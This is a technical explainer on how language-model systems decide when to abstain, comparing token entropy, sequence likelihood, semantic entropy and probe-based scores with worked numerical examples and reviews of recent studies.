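# Token-level and sequence-level uncertainty signals for language model abstention

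## Abstention as a choice of text unit, score and threshold

Language models can produce false text, and it usually reads just like true text. One remedy is abstention, in which the system withholds a piece of text, or replies "I don't know", when a score indicates that the text is likely to be wrong. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly for any refusal to provide an answer, including refusals based on human values. Research on uncertainty mostly uses the narrower sense.

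*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces abstention to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for a classifier that may reject an input, given one penalty for a mistake and another for a rejection. A classifier makes a single decision per input, so the unit it can reject is fixed. Because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, the designer of an abstaining system has to choose which unit of text to withhold, along with a score that ranks those units by how likely they are to be wrong and a threshold on that score.

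### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

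Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. An even split between two tokens gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2.

The chain rule of probability links single tokens to whole answers. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

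An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. This product is a common measure of the model's uncertainty, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*. But it is the probability of sampling this exact string, not the probability that the string is true. Each additional token also multiplies the product by at most 1, so long answers tend to score low whether or not they are right.

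### What a system can withhold

Declining a question before the model has written anything takes the least computation. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that the model knows the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. The predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the prompt often carries little information about which line of reasoning the model will take, or where it will go wrong.

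Their own system can stop at any token. They add a special token that halts generation and give it a fixed reward between 0 and 1, while a correct final answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The system stops when the estimated chance of a correct final answer drops below the fixed reward. The estimate comes from a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its text is correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the 2024 model Phi-3 got 16% right without abstention. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, against 34% for the baseline methods. The system's main weakness is that it loses some correct answers by stopping early, because a line of reasoning that looks bad sometimes recovers.

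Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a blunter rule, under which the model stops and outputs "I don't know" once any token's probe score passes a threshold. They tested it with Llama-3.3-70B, a late-2024 model, on a benchmark of short factual questions. Without the rule, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The rule raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also eliminated roughly half of the correct answers.

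Withholding a whole long answer is wasteful when only part of it is doubtful. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which states a profession, a nationality and a date. If a model is unsure only of the day, the system can delete the doubtful claim or replace it with a vaguer one such as "born in 1897". Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, deleted the least certain claims from each GPT-4 output. On biographies, this raised the share of outputs with no false claims from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. Deletion suits biographies because their facts are separate from one another. In a calculation, later statements depend on earlier ones, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that filtering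 claims as if they were independent fails there.

For short questions, the usual arrangement is simpler. The model finishes its answer, and the system returns it if the score clears the threshold and "I don't know" if it does not. The system can also sample several answers and decline the question when they disagree. The score then applies to the question as a whole, so the system rejects a correct answer along with the scattered wrong ones.

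### Where "wrong" has a clear meaning

Testing an abstaining system requires labels that mark each text unit as right or wrong, and single tokens can rarely be labeled this way. Words like "the" and "of", for example, are neither true nor false. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) builds a score for claims from word probabilities and sets the value for every function word to 1, meaning complete certainty.

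Obeso and colleagues chose the entity (a name, a date, a citation) as a small unit with usable labels. The error may still be in only part of an entity, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". The automatic labels are also noisy. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. Some false sentences contain no false entity, because the error is in the stated relation between real people or places.

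A claim is a much safer unit because it is true or false, at least against some agreed body of knowledge. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) defines a claim as an atomic proposition. A short answer to a factual question amounts to one claim, which makes trivia questions convenient for research on abstention. A thirty-sentence biography is neither right nor wrong as a whole, unless one adopts the strict rule that a single false claim makes the whole biography wrong. When the unit is a question, "wrong" has to refer to the model's answers, either to one particular answer or to how often the model fails when it answers repeatedly.

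One can build sets of candidate tokens that contain the correct next token with a guaranteed probability, but Mohri and Hashimoto point out that these token-level guarantees do not translate into guarantees that a whole sequence is correct.

### Four signals and what they require

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. Computing it requires the probabilities at each step but no additional model runs.

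Length-normalized likelihood is the mean log probability of the tokens in a finished answer, so computing it requires only those tokens' probabilities.

Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers to the same prompt and a way to group those with the same meaning. It is the entropy over these groups, so it excludes uncertainty about wording alone.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced P(True), which requires a second query. The system shows the model the proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability the model assigns to "True".

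A correctness probe needs more than any of these because it requires both access to the model's activations and labelled examples. A commercial service that returns only text rules out token entropy and likelihood.

The choice of text unit also limits which scores can be used. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) restricts likelihood and entropy to the tokens of one claim, and suggests a separate P(True) query for each claim. Sampling-based scores are harder to apply to single claims because a second sampled biography, for example, may not mention the claim.

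### Two thresholds on ten answers

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The table lists ten answers with invented scores, where a higher score means more confidence. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is just low enough to accept that row's answer.

| Answer | Score | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
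|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.92 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0.90 | no | 30% | 33% |
| D | 0.85 | yes | 40% | 25% |
| E | 0.80 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| F | 0.70 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| G | 0.60 | no | 70% | 29% |
| H | 0.55 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| I | 0.40 | no | 90% | 33% |
| J | 0.30 | no | 100% | 40% |

Without abstention, the system gets four of ten answers wrong. At a threshold of 0.75 it returns A to E, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%. At a threshold of 0.50 it returns A to H, for a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 25%. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 therefore withholds three more answers, two correct and one wrong.

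The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here it jumps early because answer C is wrong but has high confidence. C raises the error rate most at low coverage, where few other answers are included, so a system that answers three of these questions has a higher error rate than one that answers six. Any threshold strict enough to exclude C also excludes D, E, F and H, which are all correct.

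*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With six correct answers in ten, a perfect ordering has no errors up to 60% coverage. At 50% coverage, the error rate for the scores in the table is 20 points higher than for a perfect ordering. At 80% the two match, since any eight of the ten answers include at least two wrong ones. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes performance across all coverage levels. Averaging the last column of the table gives an approximate area of 0.22, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ordering.

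Coverage and selective risk have to be considered together. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones. The paper therefore compares systems at equal coverage. This is especially important for models trained to abstain by themselves, because training fixes their coverage, whereas an operator can change an external threshold at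 any time.

### Ranking and calibration

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score orders answers, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets a more confident score than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

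Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of answers with a score of 0.70 should be correct. The ten scores average 0.70, but only 60% of the ten answers are correct, so the scores are somewhat overconfident.

A score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Dividing every score in the table by ten preserves their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.79, and thresholds of 0.075 and 0.050 accept the same answers as 0.75 and 0.50 did. But the new scores are far too low as probabilities, since none exceeds 0.10 and 60% of the answers are correct. If all ten answers instead get a score of 0.60, calibration on these ten is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold accepts either all the answers or none.

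Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibrating scores without changing their order leaves the accepted answers, and hence their error rate, unchanged at every level of coverage. They also tested temperature scaling on image classifiers. This method divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can reorder items slightly. In their experiments, it improved calibration considerably but left the gap to the perfect ordering about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the items, narrowed the gap most.

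Calibration matters for abstention when the threshold is derived from the values assigned to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose that passing a question to a human expert is worth three quarters as much as a correct answer, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The system should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%, and a threshold of 0.75 implements that rule only if the scores are calibrated. A developer with enough labelled answers can instead tune the threshold directly to a target risk, in which case the scores need to rank answers well but don't need to be calibrated.

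*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the models of its time as well calibrated on single tokens, particularly in multiple-choice questions, but warns against using the probability of a whole sequence to judge its quality. Multiple choice is a special case because the next token is the letter of the answer. In free text, a model may have several good ways to begin the same answer, and its probability is split among them.

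## Per-token entropy and why it can misread the answer

For a question x and the text so far, y₁ to yₜ₋₁, the token entropy at position t is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Natural logarithms give the result in nats instead of bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An answer of n tokens has n such values, so a system that scores whole answers must reduce them to one number, such as their average, their maximum, or the value at the first token.

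Per-token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, but a system deciding whether to abstain needs to measure uncertainty about the answer. Entropy can be high even for a fact the model would get right every time, because the model may spread its probability over several phrasings. It can also be low when the answer is wrong, since a model that has generated the first syllable of a wrong name may complete the name with near certainty.

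### Which distribution, and how much of it

The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Most systems change these probabilities before sampling. They divide the logits by a temperature T, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely token. Top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

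Temperature scaling and top-p sampling can each change the entropy a great deal. Suppose four tokens have raw probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.30 bits. A temperature of 0.7 lowers it to 0.07 bits, and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then leaves a single token, so the entropy becomes 0. Greedy decoding always leaves a single token, so entropy computed after it is 0 at every position for every question.

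The raw distribution is therefore the safer basis for an abstention score, since it doesn't change with the sampling settings. The processed distribution is the right one for predicting how much repeated samples will vary. A threshold tuned on one distribution isn't valid for the other.

A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, but commercial interfaces that return probabilities return only the top few. A developer can rescale these to add up to 1, which ignores the rest of the vocabulary, or treat the remainder as one extra token. Neither method gives the exact entropy, because it is unknown how the remaining probability is spread across tokens. If 5% of the probability lies outside the top 20 in a vocabulary of 100,000, that spread can add as much as 0.05 × log₂ 100,000, or about 0.8 bits. If only 0.1% lies outside, it adds less than 0.02 bits. The approximation is therefore good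 when the model is nearly certain and worst when it is uncertain, which is when abstention matters.

### Access to token probabilities

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit. With a commercial service, access depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the request settings. OpenAI's interface shows how much this access can vary.

OpenAI's API can return log probabilities ("logprobs") for the tokens of a response. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user gives a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, a model that answers without a reasoning phase. But another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the GPT-5 series error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

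Some later models have a setting that turns reasoning off. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return log probabilities when the reasoning effort is "none", but that the list is empty when structured outputs, which force the response into a fixed format, are switched on. This is a problem because the user wanted a confidence score for classification labels, where a fixed format is most useful.

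The newest models no longer accept that setting. GPT-5.6 still accepts an effort of "none", according to an OpenAI migration guide, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of November 2026. If the older rule still holds, these four models return no token probabilities. This is an inference from the two rules, and a test request to each model would confirm or refute it.

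Even when log probabilities are available, they may not be the model's original values. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI computes the returned values separately and masks the probability of any token sampled from below the top 20. If so, the masking hides the probabilities of the unlikely tokens that would be most useful for detecting errors.

### Token entropies add up to string entropy

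Two identities relate token entropy to uncertainty about the answer. The first connects it to string entropy, the entropy over complete token sequences, where each wording counts as a different answer.

Taking logarithms turns the chain rule's product of token probabilities into a sum:

−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Now average both sides over all the answers the model could produce, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes the string entropy. On the right, take one position and one particular prefix. Averaging −log p over the possible next tokens gives the token entropy at that prefix, by definition. What remains is to average over prefixes, so

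H(string) = Σₜ E[Hₜ],

where E stands for the average over the prefixes that the model could have written before position t. Positions after the end of an answer contribute 0.

The average over prefixes matters because a system normally measures token entropies along only one answer. Suppose a model picks one of two openings with equal probability. The first has a single possible ending and the second has four equally likely ones. The string entropy is 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 2 bits, but the token entropies add up to 1 bit along an answer with the first opening and 3 bits along an answer with the second.

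The identity also uses a sum, whereas many systems use the mean token entropy of an answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length removes the accumulated entropy that distinguishes a long uncertain answer from a short one. They tested both the sum and the mean on mathematics problems with four models from 2024. Their system extends 32 candidate solutions in parallel, so they could average token entropy across the candidates at each step, then either sum these averages or divide that sum by the number of steps.

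On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sum predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87. The mean's AUROC ranged from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.71. Much of this gap comes from length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sum scored 0.87 and the mean 0.39, but solution length alone scored 0.85 because the model's wrong solutions tend to be long. On the easier problems of GSM8K, length carried little information, and the mean beat the sum for two of the four models. The identity therefore explains what the mean leaves out, but it doesn't guarantee that the sum predicts errors better. The candidates also came from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, so even the sum only approximates the model's string entropy.

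### String entropy splits into meaning and wording

The second identity divides string entropy into a part that matters for correctness and a part that doesn't. Let Y be the string the model produces and C its meaning. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) restates the classical chain rule for two variables, H(U, V) = H(U) + H(V | U). The entropy of a pair is the entropy of one variable plus the entropy that remains in the other once the first is known.

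Applied to Y and C, the rule works in both orders:

H(Y, C) = H(Y) + H(C | Y) and H(Y, C) = H(C) + H(Y | C).

Given the question, each string has one meaning, so anyone who knows the string knows the meaning and H(C | Y) is 0. Setting the two expressions equal gives

H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y | C).

String entropy equals semantic entropy plus the expected entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. This assumes that each string has exactly one meaning, which is reasonable for short factual answers but less so for vague ones.

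Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and a model with five possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.25 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.25 | Canberra |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 | Sydney |

The string entropy is −(0.30 ln 0.30 + 2 × 0.25 ln 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 ln 0.10) = 1.51 nats. The four wordings of "Canberra" share one meaning with a total probability of 0.90, so the semantic entropy is −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.10 ln 0.10) = 0.33 nats. The difference, 1.19 nats when calculated from unrounded values, comes from the wording. The same figure follows from the probabilities of the wordings within the "Canberra" group, which are 0.30/0.90, 0.25/0.90, 0.25/0.90 and 0.10/0.90 and have an entropy of 1.32 nats. This group comes up 90% of the time,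 and "Sydney" has only one wording, so the expected wording entropy is 0.90 × 1.32 = 1.19 nats.

Almost four fifths of the string entropy, then, is unrelated to which city the model will name. Because the five answers begin with different tokens, all 1.51 nats of entropy is at the first position, and every later token is certain. A developer who looks only at the first token sees five serious candidates and no sign that four of them lead to the same city. If the five answers named five different cities with the same probabilities, the token entropy would be the same, but the semantic entropy would be 1.51 nats instead of 0.33.

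*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses a question about the capital of France to show how different wordings of the same answer can inflate entropy. Answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 nats if they name three different cities. If the first two are "Paris" and "It's Paris", the entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats.

Splitting probability among wordings can cause an error as well as a false alarm. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that begin an accepted name for it had a total probability of 0.50, spread over "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and some rarer forms. The wrong token "Mos" had 0.31, so greedy decoding picked it even though the correct answer had more probability overall. Detecting this required knowing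 the accepted names in advance, so the paper's measure is useful for analysis, but a system can't use it to decide when to abstain. Yeom and colleagues found this fragmentation mostly in small models and in models without instruction tuning. Large instruction-tuned models usually concentrate probability on one form of the name.

### After a wrong branch, the tokens look certain

The opposite misreading happens when a wrong answer has low entropy at almost every token. For example, a second model might always reply "The capital of Australia is …" and fill the gap with "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability. If each word is one token, the reply has eight tokens, including the full stop and the end token. The city token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the other seven have an entropy of 0.

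The table compares this model with the one from the previous example. The last column assumes the first model replies with only "Canberra" and an end token.

| Model | String entropy | Semantic entropy | Wording entropy | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers, 90% "Canberra" | 1.51 | 0.33 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Fixed sentence, 50% "Canberra" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.09 |

The first model is wrong one time in ten and the second half the time, yet the second has lower string entropy and much lower mean token entropy. Only semantic entropy correctly ranks the second model as less certain.

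When the second model does write "Sydney", the full stop after it is as predictable as it would be after "Canberra". Similarly, when a name spans several tokens, "ney" follows "Syd" with near certainty whatever the true capital is. The low entropy accurately describes how predictable the next token is, but it doesn't measure whether the name is right.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect in Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023, using RAGTruth, a set of model outputs with unsupported passages marked by annotators. Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported passage from supported text with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was barely above 0.5, the level expected by chance. The typical passage had six to eight tokens, so entropy was a poor signal for most of it. A system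 that withheld individual tokens by their entropy would tend to remove the start of an unsupported passage and print the rest. The first-token result also varied widely between responses, so a single threshold is unreliable even for first tokens.

Newer models show the same pattern in short factual answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025 in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In Llama-3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply after it. First-token entropy alone predicted errors nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across all 16 models, first-token entropy had an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85.

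Their main experiment tested how much depends on that token by giving each model the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue by itself. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of this improvement could come from the information in the hint, since somebody told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, they also gave four of the models wrong first tokens that fit the type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. The models followed wrong hints as readily as correct ones, usually to an answer of the right type.

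In this control, the continuation after the correct token had lower entropy than the continuation after the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. The tokens after the branch therefore contain only a little evidence about correctness. In a separate search with Llama-3.1 8B, the model usually continued the wrong opening it preferred with more confidence than the correct one.

Measuring entropy at the branch, the token where the model commits to an answer, requires locating that token. It is usually at the start of a short answer, but in a full sentence its position varies and is hard to detect. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B and located the committing token in each. The highest-entropy token was the committing token in only 20% of cases, and within one position of it in 32%. Taking the maximum entropy over an answer therefore often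 picks out a choice of phrasing. Entropy at the committing token tended to be higher in wrong answers, but the values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

### A report of near-zero entropy in small models

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that token entropy carries no information in small models. Mudgal tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Gemma families on four multiple-choice benchmarks and one yes/no benchmark. Mudgal paired each small model with a larger one that could take over difficult questions, which gave 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark. In 32 of them, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both correct and incorrect answers.

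The paper illustrates this with a question from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation from four options. The correct answer was B, but Qwen2.5-0.5B replied "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples for the same question gave D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of these answers is 1.922 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. Mudgal concludes that the model is confident about each token but not about which answer is correct.

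The two identities rule out that reading. A single-letter answer has one wording and one position, so its string entropy, semantic entropy and token entropy are the same quantity, which the five samples estimate. The paper reports that each token in these short responses has a probability above 0.999. If the probability of "D" is 0.999, the chance that at least three of five samples differ from it is about 1 in 100 million.

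Sampling settings can't explain the difference either. The paper lists a temperature of 0.7, top-p sampling with p = 0.95, and entropies computed from the top 20 logits. It does not state whether the entropies were computed before or after temperature and truncation, but in either case the samples came from a distribution at least as concentrated as the one with zero entropy, so they should all be "D".

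Averaging over a longer response could hide only a little uncertainty about the deciding letter. The paper mentions responses of 30 to 120 tokens for this model. If the reported 0.000 is a mean over 120 tokens, rounded down from just under 0.0005, the entropies total at most 0.06 bits. Even if all of that came from the deciding letter, one option would have more than 99% of the probability.

The entropy and the samples must therefore come from different distributions. Perhaps the single response used greedy decoding and the code computed entropy after that step, which would always give 0. The five samples may have used another prompt, or the code may have measured a token other than the letter. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation is correct.

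Other figures suggest measurement problems. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 5% to 8%. Scores this far below chance usually mean the evaluation failed to recognize many of the answers. Each combination also had only 20 to 50 questions.

None of this contradicts the paper's finding that disagreement among samples can help decide when to pass a question to a better model. Passing uncertain questions to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the larger models, raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. But the study doesn't establish that token entropy is uninformative in small models. Sok and colleagues found that first-token entropy predicted errors in experiments that included models of 270 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters.

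Mudgal's results for Gemma3-1B are at least consistent with the identities. The model had near-zero token entropy and near-zero semantic entropy because it repeatedly gave the same wrong answers. No entropy measure, token-level or semantic, can detect such errors.

### When one token carries the answer

Multiple choice is the clearest case in which token entropy measures doubt about the answer. The model must reply with the letter first, which the prompt can request. Several tokens can stand for one letter, such as "A" with and without a leading space, so the developer adds up the probabilities for each letter, discards tokens that match no option, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The entropy of this distribution is the semantic entropy, obtained without sampling. The same method works for yes/no questions.

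When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the token distribution is more precise than a handful of samples. Suppose the model gives one option a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10. The entropy is 0.47 bits, and a single pass through the model gives this value exactly. With five samples, there is a 59% chance that all five name the leading option, which would make the estimated entropy 0. The advantage disappears if the model writes out its reasoning before the letter, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice by then and the letter follows with near certainty.

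First-token entropy is only partly reliable for short free-text answers, because different answers can start with the same token. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that should answer "Adam Smith" but writes "Adam Levine", where the error starts at the second token. First-token entropy can be low in such a case because the model is uncertain only about the surname. For Qwen3.5-9B, at least a quarter of the wrong answers to short factual questions began with a token that could have started a correct one.

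The first token of a refusal also determines much of what follows. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models choose between answering a question and replying with something like "I don't know". They used a separate set of unanswerable questions to collect the tokens that begin such replies. For each new question, they subtracted the highest logit among these refusal openers from the highest logit among all other tokens. A positive margin means the model leans toward answering.

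The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On one question with no known answer, Qwen3.5-4B's strongest answering token had a logit 3.25 higher than its strongest refusal token, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable.

The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three question sets, each containing both answerable and unanswerable questions. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in a full greedy response in 97.6% of cases on average (range 95.8% to 98.7%). Under greedy decoding, the sign shows whether the first token will be a refusal opener, so this figure measures how often the rest of the response is consistent with that token. The margin is less suited to predicting sampled responses because it compares only the most likely token in each group, whereas sampling depends on each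 group's total probability.

It is easier to predict whether a model will refuse than whether it should. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and question sets. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and toward refusing 32% of the answerable ones. A small classifier that uses the individual contributions of selected model components to the margin, instead of their sum, cut these false refusals to 13%. The unanswerable questions in the study had no definitive answer or lacked the necessary context, so the results don't extend to wrong answers to questions with known answers, which are the usual target of an abstention score.

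## Sequence likelihood, with and without length normalization

Token entropy depends on the whole distribution over the next token, whereas likelihood uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. An answer of n tokens therefore has n probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, which the system must combine into one score before it can apply a threshold. How it combines them matters because answers differ in length and an error often involves only one or two tokens.

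### Four ways to combine token probabilities

- The sum of the log probabilities, log p₁ + … + log pₙ, is the logarithm of the answer's probability, by the chain rule.
- The mean divides this sum by n. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the inverse of that number is the perplexity.
- The minimum is the probability of the least likely token.
- A quantile comes from sorting the token probabilities from lowest to highest and taking the value a fixed fraction of the way up. The 0 quantile is the minimum and the 0.5 quantile is the median.

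The table applies the sum and mean of token log-probabilities to three invented answers of 20 tokens each. It gives the sum as the product of the token probabilities and the mean as their geometric mean. These conversions don't change the order of the answers.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Mean | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, one doubtful name | 19 near 1, one at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
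| Correct, many possible wordings | all at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct, one unusual word | 19 near 1, one at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the wrong answer in the top two rows, the model's only real uncertainty is about the name, and it would write a different name half the time. In the correct answer, the model is slightly uncertain at every step, but only about how to phrase the fact. The product is four times higher for the wrong answer, and the mean is also higher. Only the minimum ranks the correct answer above the wrong one.

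Length normalization can't correct this error. It divides the summed token log-probabilities of two equally long answers by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

Suppose the third answer is correct but says that somebody "hails from" a town, where "comes from" was much more likely. The word "hails" has a probability of 0.2, so the minimum ranks this answer below the wrong one. The median is not affected by either "hails" or the doubtful name, so it gives the two answers the same score. None of the four methods ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, because none accounts for what the unlikely token means.

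### How length affects the sum and the mean

If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is 0.59 for 5 tokens, 0.12 for 20 and about 0.00003 for 100. A system that abstains when the product is below 0.3 would give the shortest answer and withhold the other two, even though the token probabilities are the same in all three.

The mean also has a problem, because predictable tokens dilute a doubtful one. The model in the earlier example names Canberra or Sydney with equal probability. If it replies "Sydney" and an end token, the mean is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. If it writes the full sentence of eight tokens, the mean is the eighth root of 0.5, or 0.92. The product is 0.50 and the chance of error is the same in both cases, but a threshold of 0.8 on the mean would withhold the one-word reply and return the sentence.

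Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, identified a second reason why the mean favors long outputs. They found that average token probability rises with position in translations by FLAN-T5 Base, a small model from 2022. Early tokens are the hardest to predict, so a longer translation has a larger share of easy tokens and a higher mean.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both effects with three 2024 models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each model on each of eight translation datasets, they fitted a straight line relating uncertainty to output length. In all 24 cases, uncertainty rose with length with the sum and fell with the mean, though a few of the declines were close to zero. The slopes were much steeper for the sum in translation, but steeper for the mean on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries.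 Normalization on XSum therefore replaced a mild length bias with a stronger one in the opposite direction.

### The case for the likelihood of the greedy answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the unnormalized sum is the right score, provided that it belongs to the model's most likely answer. They call their version G-NLL, for the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer:

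G-NLL = −Σₜ log maxᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The derivation starts from scoring rules, which assign a loss to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score sets the loss to −log p(y) for an outcome y. If the outcomes come from the model's own distribution, the expected loss is the string entropy.

The zero-one score uses a simpler loss. It is 0 if the outcome is the model's most likely string, y*, and 1 if it is any other string. The outcome is y* with probability p(y* | x), so the expected loss is

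0 · p(y* | x) + 1 · (1 − p(y* | x)) = 1 − p(y* | x).

Taking −log p(y* | x) instead preserves the ranking. It depends on only one answer, so it is easier to compute than string entropy, which is estimated by averaging over many possible answers.

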